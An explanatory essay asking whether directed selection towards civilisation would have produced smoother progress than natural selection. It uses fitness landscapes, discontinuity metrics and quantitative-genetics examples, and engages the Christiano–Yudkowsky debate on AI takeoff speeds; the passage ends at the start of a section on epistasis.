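# Whether selecting for a distant goal gives smoother progress than blind search

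## What is being asked, and what counts as smoother progress?

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring. It produced human beings, and through them science and cities, without selecting for either. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo (2020) asked whether "more direct optimisation for reaching civilisation" would have led there more gradually, by "much more continuous paths" than the one our ancestors took. Optimisation here means any process that repeatedly tries variants and keeps those that score well on some measure, so the same question arises for breeders, engineers and computer programs that search for designs.

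A comparison with chimpanzees prompted Ngo's question. The human and chimpanzee lines separated only a few million years ago, which is recent in animal evolution, and since then humans have developed language, art and science and come to dominate the planet. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* notes that people who expect abrupt progress in artificial intelligence usually cite this history as evidence. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, objected that evolution had not mainly been selecting for technology or culture, so a sudden rise in them shows little about a process that does select for them. Whether that objection holds depends on the answer to Ngo's question. Perhaps evolution took an odd route through the possible minds, and a more direct route would have been gradual. Or perhaps culture is of little use to an animal until it has several other abilities, in which case a direct route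 would have contained much the same jump. Ngo called the arguments quite speculative and found his own versions of the question hard to make precise. Much of the difficulty is that "direct" and "continuous" each have several meanings.

### How natural selection searches

Members of a species differ from one another, and they inherit some of these differences. If an inherited difference leads its carriers to leave more surviving offspring than others do, a larger share of the next generation carries it. Biologists call an animal's reproductive success its fitness. New differences come from mutations, which are changes in the genetic material that arise whether or not they would help the animal. Over thousands of generations, the helpful mutations accumulate.

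In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright gave biologists a way to picture this. He had to present his theory to a congress without mathematics, as *Adaptive multiscapes* recounts, and he described a terrain, now known as a fitness landscape. Each place on the terrain is a possible genotype (the full set of an organism's genes), neighbouring places are one mutation apart, and height is fitness. A population moves across the terrain in small steps, and selection pushes it uphill. A genotype is a local peak if every single mutation from it leads downhill, even when there is far higher ground elsewhere. Wright knew the picture was a severe simplification. With two variants at each of L sites there are 2^L genotypes, as *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* sets out, so twenty sites give more than a million, and no flat map can show which of them are neighbours. A fixed terrain also cannot show a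 change in the environment.

An example with two genetic sites shows why natural selection cannot favor a variant for its future benefits. An animal with the old variant at both sites has a fitness of 10, an animal with one new variant has 9, and an animal with both has 15. A breeder who knew these figures would accept a generation with lower fitness to reach 15 in the next. Natural selection reduces the number of animals with one new variant, usually before the other appears in the same animal. The later gain doesn't affect which animals breed now, because whether a variant spreads depends on how its current carriers fare in their current surroundings. *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps* uses the term "accessible path" for a route along which fitness never falls. No such path leads from 10 to 15 in this example.

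Populations sometimes cross regions of low fitness. In a small population, luck in who breeds can make a harmful variant common, a process called random drift. Wright thought drift mattered because it makes such crossings possible, while selection alone holds a population on whatever local peak it has reached.

### What "directed" and "blind" can mean

"Selecting for a distant goal" could mean at least four things, and a combination lock with ten dials of ten digits helps distinguish them.

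Under an end-state reward, only the finished goal counts. The lock opens only for the correct combination, so a nearly correct guess gets the same result as an entirely wrong one. With ten billion combinations, a person who never repeats a guess needs about five billion tries on average.

A display that shows how many dials are in the right position would add a distance reward, which is a reward for measured similarity to the goal. The person could then turn one dial until the number goes up, leave it there and move on to the next, and the lock would open after at most ninety turns.

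A precursor reward is given for abilities that someone believes are needed to reach the goal, whether or not they resemble it. The lock has no good equivalent. For civilisation, it could mean favouring animals that imitate accurately or teach their young. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical rewards, speak of a shaped reward. In his exchange with Ngo, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that selecting monkeys for progress towards civilisation would give a more continuous path, "at least if we get to use a shaped reward", by which he meant selecting the animals that showed signs of intelligence or culture.

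A designer with foresight, such as an engineer, can persist with a prototype that works worse than the old machine because she has a reason to expect the finished one to work better. She can also alter many parts together. In the two-site example, she would make both changes at once and go straight from 10 to 15. This gets her across the valley, but it isn't obviously smoother progress, because the record of her designs contains a leap that natural selection would never have made. Shah raised a similar point against Ngo, using nuclear weapons as his example. He argued that better understanding can lead people to more fundamental insights, which can produce discontinuities.

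In Ngo's own version, the breeder picks the monkeys that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. That is a distance reward or a precursor reward, depending on what the breeder looks for, and it requires a breeder who can recognise progress. With an end-state reward, every monkey would score zero until some of them had a civilisation, so the breeder would have no grounds for preferring one to another.

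"Blind" search can also mean several things. Natural selection is blind to civilisation but selects closely for reproductive fitness, whereas random drift has no selection criterion. Novelty search, a method from computer science, keeps designs that differ from those already found, however badly they perform. All three ignore the distant goal, but there is no reason to expect the same pattern of progress from them. A search rewarded only for reaching the end state also belongs with drift until its first success, because until then the goal doesn't affect what survives. Ngo's comparison is with natural selection, so a result about random search does not settle it.

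### What smoothness is a property of

Whether progress looks smooth depends on which quantity is measured. Shah gave the example of a student who spends years on physics and then turns to abstract algebra because he needs it for general relativity. His physics has prepared him, so he learns algebra fast. A chart of his ability in algebra shows a sharp jump that doesn't appear in a chart of his ability in physics. Physics was his target metric, the quantity he was working to raise. Algebra was an untargeted metric, where a jump is less surprising.

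A fair comparison must therefore measure both processes by the same metric. For example, the growth of technology in human evolution should be compared with the growth of technology under a breeder who selects for civilisation, not with whatever else the breeder's animals happened to get better at. The choice of metric can also decide the answer. If the metric is the number of correct dials on the lock, someone guessing at random hovers around one and then jumps to ten, while someone with the display climbs one dial at a time. If the metric is only whether the lock is open, both stay at zero until they jump to one.

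Civilisation is like the open lock if a society either has it or lacks it. Every route then contains a jump, so this metric can't show which route is smoother. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets aside first appearances for a related reason. Measured against a history of no progress, the step from zero to one equals infinitely many years of progress. Ngo's question therefore needs a graded metric, such as the number of skills a population can pass on or the complexity of its tools.

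The essay *continuous takeoff is a bad name* argues that the real disagreement is over whether future progress will resemble past progress, not whether it will be continuous in the mathematical sense. It uses examples like an S-shaped curve, which is continuous but whose bend can't be predicted from its early part, and a regular staircase, which is discontinuous but easy to predict. The distinction matters especially for evolution, because mutations and generations are discrete, so every evolutionary record is a staircase when seen from close up. Smoothness should therefore be judged by how far a step departs from the steps before it.

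### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for its bearing on AI, has turned this idea into a number. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate:

size of discontinuity = (gain since the last data point ÷ earlier gain per year) − years that actually passed

Suppose that a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts reports discontinuities of more than ten years and counts those of a hundred or more as large. The group's example from computer chess, a jump in ratings in 2007, was a discontinuity of a bit over five years.

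These figures involve a good deal of judgement. The researchers decide by eye whether the earlier trend was linear or exponential and where it began, and they reserve "robust" for cases that clearly break with an established trend. The formula also counts long pauses followed by sudden catching-up as smooth, which matters for evolution because many people would call such a record abrupt. If a metric doesn't change for a century and then makes the whole century's expected progress in one step, the discontinuity is zero.

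A jump in level is also different from a change in rate. In the example, the metric leaps to 800 and may then go back to gaining 2 units a year. If it instead started gaining 10 units a year, without a leap, it would rise by the same 200 units over twenty years. With yearly data, the first year of faster growth would count as a discontinuity of only four years. If the same history were measured every five years, the first reading after the change would count as a discontinuity of twenty years, enough for AI Impacts to report it. Sammy Martin (2020), in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, counts both a sudden rise in level and a sudden switch to a faster rate as discontinuities. He treats a curve that accelerates throughout according to a single rule as continuous but fast.

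Rescaling a chart can have as large an effect. A population that doubles every century for a thousand years grows from 1 to 1,024. On an ordinary scale, the last century contributes half of the final total, and relative to a straight line fitted to the first nine centuries, the tenth is a discontinuity of about 800 years. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the whole record is a straight line and the discontinuity is zero. The length of the time axis also matters. The same growth is about 0.7 per cent a year, which few people living through it would notice, but at the end of a chart showing a million years of constant population, it looks almost vertical. Martin makes the same point about world economic output, which fits a single accelerating trend over ten thousand years but seems, on a scale of millennia, to explode with the industrial revolution.

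Any rising record can be drawn as a straight line by relabelling its vertical axis, so calling human evolution abrupt means very little without a metric and a time scale. Comparing two processes is more informative because any relabelling applies to both, but even then the result can reverse with the scale. A leap from 1 to 10 is bigger than a leap from 100 to 200 on a logarithmic scale, but smaller on an ordinary one. A claim that directed selection is smoother deserves more trust if it holds on both scales.

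### Speed and the chance of arriving

In the lock example, the display makes the search more gradual, faster, and more likely to succeed within a lifetime. These three advantages are easy to confuse because they occur together. *More on disambiguating "discontinuity"* separates some of the ideas that get mixed up: a break with the earlier curve, the steepness of the curve, and the clock time that passes.

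A breeder might produce in five thousand years what took nature five million, and her animals might still pass through the same plateaus and leaps. Her process would be faster but no smoother. The AI Impacts measure would make it look smoother, because it measures each leap in years of earlier progress. A leap worth two million years in nature would be worth two thousand in her records. Counting generations would not remove the problem if she also needed fewer of them. It seems better to compare each leap with the length of the record before it, which gives the same fraction in both cases.

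The chance of reaching a goal has to be measured separately from the smoothness of progress towards it. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* measures this chance as navigability, the share of simulated populations that reach the highest peak of a fitness landscape within a thousand mutational steps. The researchers built 200 random landscapes for each of two models of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, and ran a thousand populations on each landscape. Two landscapes could have the same navigability even if populations climb one steadily and reach the top of the other in a few large jumps.

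A directed process might climb more smoothly when it succeeds, yet succeed less often. We can't estimate the odds of success from human evolution, because it is a single run that succeeded. Simulations can provide many runs, but averaging them can hide sudden leaps. If a hundred populations each make one sudden leap at a different time, their average rises gradually even though no single population did.

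## Why might selecting for an outcome make progress towards it smoother?

A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, and chimpanzees are far worse than humans at making technology. If evolution had been selecting mainly for technological ability, this comparison would suggest that tripling a system's computing power, with a little further tuning, can expand its abilities enormously. It would then be a strong precedent for abrupt progress in AI. Christiano agrees with this reasoning but denies that evolution was selecting mainly for technological ability. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his reply at length and calls it the changing selection pressures argument.

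### Christiano's argument

Chimpanzees have to find food, escape predators and deal with rivals to leave offspring. Hardly any of this requires science or building on what earlier generations learned. Christiano thinks these tasks draw on some of the abilities behind human success, since otherwise evolution would never have produced humans, but that the overlap is small. If he is right, there may well be simple changes that would make a chimpanzee much better at technology, but that natural selection would not have favored because they brought few extra offspring.

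Christiano says humans are clearly better than chimpanzees at the tasks chimpanzees face, but by a much less striking margin. AI Impacts finds it unclear whether humans surpass earlier hominids (the human line and its close relatives) by an unusual amount in short-term physical and social success. It expects that selection for human-like success could produce agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that resembled humans but were somewhat less capable. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano went further and called it conceivable that a mind as smart as a crow, but designed for science, would beat humans at science by a wide margin. He pointed to chess, which people once thought made full use of human intelligence, but which a program can play better than any human using far less computation than an insect's brain. Nobody has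 produced either kind of mind, so these are predictions of the argument rather than evidence for it.

The traits that natural selection favors can also change. Accurate throwing presumably helps an animal that feeds in trees very little, but it might greatly help descendants that hunt on open ground. Christiano thinks a skill can quickly go from making no difference to making a large one, and natural selection cannot prepare a population for this.

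Christiano draws the general rule from this that selection changes continuously on its target metric but can change extremely fast on untargeted metrics. He says that the features of human technology that nobody is trying to improve change rapidly all the time. AI Impacts gives the example of aircraft width. The first aeroplane was forty feet wide, and its makers did not work up to that from machines the size of an albatross. Few people find this jump surprising, because few care about width for its own sake. Christiano's rule is a generalisation from experience with technology, and he does not derive it from anything more basic.

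He applies the rule to AI by adding that developers will select for usefulness throughout, so usefulness will probably rise steadily. He concedes that something like evolution's switches occurs within the training of a single AI model, but says it does not occur across the machine learning community. Ngo disputes this, and only the record of AI development can settle the disagreement.

Christiano also argues that the prior probability of his explanation, meaning how likely it seemed before anyone considered the human case, limits how much we can learn from that case about the nature of intelligence. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. Let p be the prior probability that evolution selected for other things and then switched late, and suppose that such a switch would certainly have left an abrupt record. Then even if intelligence has no threshold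 at which abilities suddenly multiply, the probability of an abrupt record was at least p. The record can therefore multiply the odds in favour of a threshold by at most 1/p.

If someone starts with a credence of 20 per cent in a threshold (odds of 1 to 4) and sets p at one half, the human case can raise her credence to 33 per cent at most. If she sets p at one tenth, it can raise her credence as high as 71 per cent, so the limit is weak. The point therefore matters mainly for people who already found the explanation fairly likely. It also weakens if a late switch would often have left a gradual record.

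### Which traits did selection favour?

In the discussion below *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo asked whether other species lack culture because of "an evolutionary oversight". Shah objected to the wording, using his example of the physicist who suddenly picks up abstract algebra. Nobody would call the physicist's late start an oversight or a strange path through the possible fields of study, because he was learning physics. If he had studied algebra before any physics, his ability in algebra would not have jumped like this. Shah said the same of evolution, which was selecting for reproductive fitness and not for "proto-culture", the rudiments of teaching, imitation and language. He proposed dropping words like "trying", "dumb" and "optimisation" and discussing only which traits selection favours.

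The reason evolution's progress was abrupt affects what we should expect from AI. If the reason is that evolution is a poor optimiser, AI developers who are poor optimisers might make abrupt progress too. Ngo thought human developers have blind spots of their own and can take a long time to notice a breakthrough. But their competence matters much less if progress was abrupt because evolution selected for something else. Shah said he would expect continuous progress even from developers as "dumb" as evolution, as long as they kept judging their systems by usefulness.

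Ngo replied that the two descriptions are roughly equivalent: because culture eventually raises fitness a great deal, one can say either that evolution wasn't selecting for culture or that it was selecting for fitness badly. Shah agreed that the second description isn't wrong, but thought it useless for prediction. He said one could similarly conclude from his present skill at algebra that he had been optimising for it all along. He admitted that this parody overstated his case, since "evolution is always optimising for fitness" does predict something.

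Shah then avoided the dispute over words by asking whether a monkey with a mutation that gives it a little proto-culture would have more young. If it would, selection was favouring culture early on, and the late arrival of advanced culture needs some other explanation.

Christiano expects the answer to be no, or at least not many more, because selection acts on individuals. Human intelligence is very good for groups, but an individual gains very little by passing on what it knows. Suppose an animal spends time showing twenty unrelated neighbours how to open a nut. On average, she has 0.1 fewer offspring because of the lost time, and each neighbour has 0.1 more. The group gains almost two offspring overall, but an inherited tendency to teach becomes rarer because the teacher has fewer young and her neighbours have more. A breeder who wanted culture could still choose to breed from the teacher's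 young.

The obstacle is smaller within families. If the animal teaches only her own four young, and each has an even chance of carrying the tendency, then the carriers among them gain 0.2 offspring on average, more than the 0.1 she loses. Ngo similarly objected that many altruistic behaviours have got past this barrier, for example by starting among relatives. The biologist Kevin Laland has suggested that language did too. Chimpanzees behave altruistically in some ways, so Ngo found it hard to see why proto-culture would have failed to appear if it had been even more useful to them. He still gave what he called a very rough credence of 45 per cent to the lack of direct selection being the most important reason why other species lack advanced cultural skills. That seems fair, since the evidence on this point is mostly plausible reasoning on both sides.

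### A late switch to intelligence

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* restates Christiano's argument as a claim about timing. Martin argues that for a long time evolution raised intelligence only indirectly and intermittently, through social competition. It then "briefly switched" to selecting for intelligence, which grew very rapidly but continuously. One reader objected that evolution always selects for genetic fitness. Martin answered that it does, but the traits that raise fitness keep changing. He compared this to the invention of the aeroplane, which few people worked on until a burst of activity brought large gains.

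Martin says there is no evidence that evolution put a roughly constant effort into raising human intelligence. That is a fair reply to anyone who assumes constant effort, but it doesn't show that a switch in selection took place. For that, he relies on Christiano's reasoning, not on fossils or genes. His use of "continuous" also needs care, because such a switch could produce the sudden change of rate that he counts as a discontinuity. Only the growth after the switch is continuous by his definition.

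### The argument in numbers

A standard equation in genetics, due to Russell Lande, makes it possible to calculate the effect of a switch. It predicts how the average values of several traits in a population change over one generation:

change in trait means = G × β

Here β (beta) lists the strength of selection on each trait, which is how much an animal's relative fitness rises with that trait while the other traits stay the same. G is a table of the heritable variation in the population. It contains the variance of each trait, which measures how widely animals differ in it, and the covariance of each pair of traits, which measures how far animals with more of one tend to inherit more of the other. Lande and Price (1989), in *Genetic Correlations and Maternal Effect Coefficients Obtained from Offspring-Parent Regression*, note that predicting the response to selection, natural or artificial,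 requires both. With two traits, T and F, the equation for T becomes:

change in T = (variance of T × selection on T) + (covariance × selection on F)

The equation for F is the same with the letters exchanged. Because of the covariance term, a trait can change even when selection does not act on it directly. *Bigger Brains Led to Bigger Bodies?* (Grabowski 2016) cites experiments in which selection on either brain size or body size also changed the other, because some of the same genes affect both. For example, *The effect of selection on brain and body size association in rats* (Atchley 1984) reports changes in brain size during long-term selection on body weight gain.

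Let T be a target trait, such as a capacity for technology, and let F be a fitness trait that brings more offspring. Each has a variance of 1, their covariance is 0.1, and both start at zero. In one population, selection of strength 0.01 acts on F alone for 900 generations. Conditions then change, and selection of the same strength acts on T alone for another 100. In a second population, a breeder selects for T from the start.

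| Selection | Generations | Gain in T per generation | T at the end | F at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On F alone | 900 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Then on T alone | 100 | 0.01 | 1.9 | 9.1 |
| On T throughout | 190 | 0.01 | 1.9 | 0.19 |

The first population makes 53 per cent of its progress in T (1.0 of 1.9 units) in the last tenth of its history. The breeder's population reaches the same level at a constant rate in 190 generations. Neither population meets a cliff or a valley in the fitness landscape. A small increase in T was equally available in every generation, and the first population's sudden acceleration comes entirely from the change in what selection rewarded.

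Fitness itself does not accelerate. In each generation, selection raises average fitness by very nearly each trait's change multiplied by the strength of selection on it. That is 0.01 × 0.01, or a hundredth of one per cent, both before and after the switch. The example therefore fits Christiano's rule, since progress is steady on the target metric and changes pace tenfold on an untargeted one.

The size of the discontinuity also depends on how often the population is sampled. The first generation after the switch makes ten generations' worth of progress in one, so on AI Impacts' measure it is a discontinuity of only nine generations. An observer who sampled the population every hundred generations would find a discontinuity of 900 generations, which is as long as the whole earlier record. Fossils are usually far apart in time, so the human record is probably more like the second case.

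The acceleration also depends on the covariance. If it were 0.5 instead of 0.1, T would rise half as fast before the switch as after it, and the last tenth of the history would contribute only 18 per cent of the total. If it were zero, T would not rise at all for the first 900 generations. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on whether the chimpanzee's task was "largely independent" of the abilities that made humans successful, as Christiano describes it. Grabowski reports that Lande, in 1979, put the correlation between brain and body size in primates at around 0.2, lower than in other mammals. In a two-trait example with equal variances, that would give a fivefold acceleration. But a correlation between brain and body size doesn't show how closely a capacity for culture was correlated with the other traits that kept the ancestors of chimpanzees alive.

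Selection on F alone also raises T in a straight line, though more slowly than selection on T does. A by-product of selection can therefore improve steadily. In this example, an abrupt record requires either the late switch that Martin describes or a change in the variation.

### What the example assumes

The calculation keeps G constant for a thousand generations. Selection can use up variation and mutation can replace it, so real populations may evolve faster or slower over time even if selection stays the same. The covariances can evolve as well, and Grabowski cites work suggesting that changes in them probably played a major role in hominin evolution. If the covariance had risen from 0.1 to 0.5 at generation 900 while selection continued to act on F alone, T would then have changed five times as fast.

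We could not tell from a record of T alone which of these had happened, but a record of F would help. If selection switched, F would slow from 0.01 a generation to 0.001, whereas if the covariance changed, it would continue at 0.01. Grabowski used a similar idea. He measured how brain and body mass vary together in living humans, chimpanzees and other primates, and used these patterns to stand in for those of extinct species. He then used Lande's equation to calculate the selection that would have produced the changes in both traits at four transitions between a chimpanzee-like ancestor and modern humans.

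His results suggest that strong selection for larger brains played a large part in the growth of both brains and bodies throughout human evolution, and may have been the only cause of a major increase in both during the transition to *Homo erectus*. He also found roughly similar constraints from brain–body covariance in all the primates he studied, including humans, which is evidence against the idea that human brains grew because their link with body size had loosened.

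This partly supports Martin's picture, since it points to direct selection on the brain within the human line. It does not show that such selection began with a switch, because the analysis starts from the common ancestor with chimpanzees and doesn't estimate how strong selection on the brain was before then. Brain size is also only a rough proxy for intelligence, and an even rougher one for a capacity for culture. The estimates depend on living primates being a fair model for extinct ones and, for most species, on observed variation being a good substitute for genetic variation.

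Shah's physicist also departs from the assumption of constant variation. His years of physics made him quicker at algebra than a beginner, whereas in the example the long period of selection on F does not make T evolve faster afterwards. If that selection doubled the variance of T, the last hundred generations would add 2.0 units instead of 1.0 and account for 69 per cent of the total. The breeder's progress might not stay steady either. She would start at the slower rate, and her population might accelerate later if she began selecting for F as preparation.

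The example also assumes that the outcome rises in proportion to T. That is a strong assumption for civilisation, because T is an inherited trait of individuals, while civilisation is accumulated by groups. AI Impacts is unsure whether humans owe their success to vastly better individual minds or to innovations such as language that let groups think together. If technology stayed at zero until T reached 1.5 and then appeared all at once, both populations would jump, the breeder's at generation 150 and the other at generation 960. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects abrupt progress, makes a version of this objection to Christiano, arguing that the suddenness comes from how minds work and not only from what evolution rewarded.

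## Can the landscape force a jump whatever is being selected?

Yudkowsky began debating Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds with him in September 2021. On humans and chimpanzees, he replied that it hardly matters what evolution was selecting for. He argued that natural selection adds genetic changes slowly and can't have added very many between an ape much like a chimpanzee and a human being, yet those changes were enough for language, mathematics and spacecraft. He concluded that some small changes to a brain that evolved for a chimpanzee's problems must let it solve a far wider range of problems.

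He called the ability humans had gained generality, meaning they could solve problems very unlike the ones that shaped the brain. Our ancestors had more offspring if they chipped good handaxes and outwitted one another. Understanding metallurgy didn't help them reproduce, yet people with the same kind of brain later built nuclear plants, using knowledge that required no new genes. If this steep rise in ability comes from the nature of minds, a breeder selecting for civilisation from the start would run into it too.

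Yudkowsky conceded that evolution had not selected chimpanzees or humans for generality, and that humans had happened upon it. So under a process that does select for it, "we should legit expect the curve of generality to look at least somewhat different". He also allowed that other kinds of mind might gain generality more gradually. But he rejected the inference that a different curve would be a smooth one.

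It is less clear how small the alteration was. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay that summarises the debate, puts about seven million years of intermediate forms between chimpanzees and humans, or nearly 300,000 generations at 25 years each. One of these intermediates, *Homo erectus*, probably had language but not mathematics, and it spread across most of the Old World without dominating it as modern humans do. A long series of changes with modest effects could have produced the same overall difference. Yudkowsky's argument shows that the whole distance was short by evolutionary standards, but it doesn't show that any single step had an enormous effect.

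### A premise that both sides share

Christiano's argument allows for simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at technology. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* thought it obvious that such changes exist, since humans arose somehow, and suspected that Ngo had been too quick to treat their existence as the crux. That seems right, because their existence is consistent with both accounts and so can't decide between them.

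*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Christiano's view with a company that forgets to set up a sales department. For years it designs better and better products but sells almost none. Then the chief executive notices the mistake, hires salespeople, and sells millions of units overnight. A chief executive who cared about profit would have hired them at the beginning, and sales would have grown as the products improved.

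A company that fits Yudkowsky's view would have had salespeople all along, but its product wouldn't work until the engineers added the last component. Its sales chart would look like the other company's, and caring more about profit would not have made the chart smoother. To tell the two companies apart, we would need to know what a salesperson could have sold in the third year.

### The charge of arguing from ignorance

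Yudkowsky also called Christiano's reasoning an argument from ignorance. As he saw it, Christiano was saying that AI developers will be doing something different from what evolution was doing when the jump happened, so things may go differently. He thought Christiano then assumed smooth progress by default, without describing how a mind's abilities depend on its design. Yudkowsky wanted him to describe the curves that combined to produce the human record, and to explain how they would combine if people were selecting for usefulness.

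The charge is fair against part of the argument. We can show that evidence is weak without having a better theory, just as we can disregard a thermometer that has been standing in the sun without knowing the true temperature. Christiano's explicit claim about evolution is of this modest kind, since he says we can't learn much from the human case about whether progress in intelligence is continuous. But this doesn't support the further claim that a directed process would have been smooth, which he bases on the history of technology.

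Yudkowsky's inference has a similar gap. He observed a jump on one route and concluded that it belongs to the landscape, but that conclusion requires some reason to think that other routes would have met the jump too. He was also unimpressed by Christiano's limit on how much the human case can teach us, saying that theories that explain away the few awkward facts we have often don't deserve a high prior probability. That is a reason to choose a small p in the earlier calculation, which weakens the limit. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* is closer to Christiano on this point, concluding that we shouldn't put too much weight on the chimpanzee comparison. It also remarks that Yudkowsky kept returning to the comparison while urging people to reason about how AI will work instead of by analogy.

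### Where was the threshold?

Christiano's most specific answer was a guess that chimpanzee and human brains differ mainly in size, or number of neurons, and that primates had been changing in this way for a long time. He said that brain size has grown at an accelerating rate in both primates and birds, but not in other animals. Chimpanzees are already about as clever as non-human animals get, so he argued that if a special step separated humans from them, it would be a coincidence that the animals just below the step were also exceptional. He thought it more natural that something started to scale long before the two lines split, and that a change in human ancestors' way of life later sped it up.

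Yudkowsky answered that if a bigger brain were enough to bring more intelligence, large dinosaurs should have evolved bigger brains first, because extra brain tissue would have used a smaller share of their energy. Elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours, but they haven't developed technology such as rockets. He inferred that the ancestors of humans had accumulated better neural machinery, which made each further increase in size more worthwhile. He agreed that most of that machinery should already have been present in the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. Ajeya Cotra, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that elephants have fewer synapses, the connections between neurons. Yudkowsky replied that an elephant could easily support more.

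Christiano answered this well. Birds are clever with very small brains, so efficient neural tissue is possible, yet primates never evolved it. We therefore can't infer that evolution would have produced a trait just because an animal could have supported it. Cotra thought it very plausible that selection for intelligence had been weak to moderate and that bigger brains had taken a few million years to evolve. She asked whether anyone had calculated how fast growth should have been if size were the main factor, and Yudkowsky had no such calculation to offer.

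The disagreement matters because it is one of the few places where Yudkowsky said what would change his mind. He said that intelligence would be less dangerous than he believes if human evolution had meant adding more of the same and getting predictably more in return. However, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that the steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first step changed rather little, while the second led to nuclear weapons. Either a threshold or a late change in what the extra neurons were selected to do would produce that pattern, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

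Christiano also argued that culture should have overtaken genetic evolution at about the time it became equally fast, because it must once have been slower. Yudkowsky asked when in human evolution that was. Both could be right, since growth over ten thousand years passes through every intermediate speed but still looks like a leap on a chart of seven million years.

### Does following a slope lead to cliffs?

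A critic of Christiano on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, argued that directed search should be more abrupt than blind search. Evolution and steepest descent, a standard method for training AI systems, both test designs close to the current one and move in the direction that improves the score fastest. A process that follows the steepest slope is more likely to reach a cliff, meaning a sudden improvement in the score, than one that wanders. The critic added that evolution takes small steps, so if it still produced rapid change, the landscape must contain some very steep places.

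The argument is correct about local slopes, and the effect is large when a design can vary in many ways. Suppose a design has 100 independent traits and the nearby ground slopes uniformly. A step in a random direction gains nothing on average, and its typical rise or fall is one tenth of the gain from an equally long step straight uphill. That fraction is one divided by the square root of the number of traits. So a directed search will usually climb a nearby steep place faster than a wandering one. A gradually increasing slope may also lead the directed search towards steeper ground.

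Culture could be an example of a slope that steepens gradually. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction r of what the previous one knew and discovers one new unit. Knowledge then settles at 1/(1 − r) units, which is 2 units for a society that keeps half of its knowledge, 50 for one that keeps 98 per cent, and 100 for one that keeps 99 per cent. If nothing is lost, knowledge grows without limit. A breeder who rewarded knowledge would have a slope to follow from the start, and it would lead her to the region where a small improvement in teaching doubles the total. Yudkowsky used the same mathematics when he compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction just below and just above its critical point.

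But two things limit the argument. First, a search that can move only a short distance at a time gains at most that distance multiplied by the steepness of the ground, so it climbs a steep slope in many small gains. The critic accepted this and thought the danger of jumps was greatest with designers who understand enough to skip the steps in between. Second, if the ground in front of a cliff is flat, every nearby design scores the same, and a process that looks for the steepest direction wanders like any other.

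The critic also admitted that one can construct landscapes in which the direct route is gradual and the indirect one is abrupt, and that we know too little about the landscape of intelligence to rule them out, but still counted the human case as small but positive evidence for abrupt progress. That is about as much as the argument can support, because it uses travel in random directions as its comparison, whereas natural selection was following a slope of its own.

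### The two-trait example with a threshold

The earlier example of selection on a capacity for technology (T) and a fitness trait (F) can show how a steep part of the landscape affects different histories. In this version, a group's performance at some technological task depends on its members' average T. Performance stays at 10 per cent until average T reaches 1.4, rises linearly to 90 per cent at 1.6, and stays there. Each history ends when T reaches 1.9.

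| Selection | Generations when performance climbs | Length of the climb | Share of the whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| On F for 900 generations, then on T | 950 to 970 | 20 generations | 2% of 1,000 |
| On T throughout | 140 to 160 | 20 generations | about 11% of 190 |
| On F throughout | 1,400 to 1,600 | 200 generations | about 11% of 1,900 |

Every population has to make the climb, even one selected for T from the start. The breeder who selects for T from the start gains 4 percentage points a generation during the climb, the same as the population that switched late, so her progress is no smoother when measured in generations. It is about five times more gradual as a share of the whole history, because the climb takes up a ninth of her time instead of a fiftieth.

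Under natural selection, the population that never switches to T climbs a tenth as fast as the breeder's, as the LessWrong critic would expect, but the two charts have the same shape when drawn at the same width. Only the late switch makes a history lopsided, because it puts the steep part at the end of a long record. Christiano is therefore right that the switch exaggerates the jump, though there would have been one without it, as Yudkowsky argues.

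Another assumption behind the table is that the breeder can measure T directly. Her selection therefore acts as a precursor reward, which guides her across the flat region below 1.4. If she could measure only performance, she would have no guidance there, just as with an end-state reward.

Variation among individuals can soften the jump. Suppose that performance is a property of each animal rather than of the group, and that T follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. When the average T is still zero, about 8 per cent of the animals are already above 1.4, so a breeder can pick them out. Average performance begins at about 15 per cent and rises only from 47 to 53 per cent while average T moves from 1.4 to 1.6. The population's average therefore rises gradually even though each animal's performance jumps. Variation would not help much with an ability, such as language, that is useless unless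 most of the group has it.

Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect a lot of flat ground. He pointed out that humans were not the fastest creatures on Earth even a thousand years ago, because building something faster than a cheetah takes a great deal of intelligence. An investor in charge of improving cheetahs, who could copy the best ideas of other species, would have studied falcons and ignored apes until very late. Christiano replied that brains become useful much earlier than this suggests, because the same abilities help an animal control its body. He expected an elephant with a human brain adapted to its body to beat an ordinary elephant, even without tools, but admitted that he didn't know much about the subject and might change his mind.

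A breeder who wants civilisation is better off than the cheetah investor, because she doesn't care about speed. She has trouble only if the early stages of culture also score zero on her measure.

### When changes depend on one another

A threshold makes the effect of a change depend on how much of something an animal already has. The effect can also depend on which other changes are present, which geneticists call epistasis. The two-site landscape described earlier is a simple case, because a new variant lowers fitness when it appears alone but raises it when the other new variant is already present.

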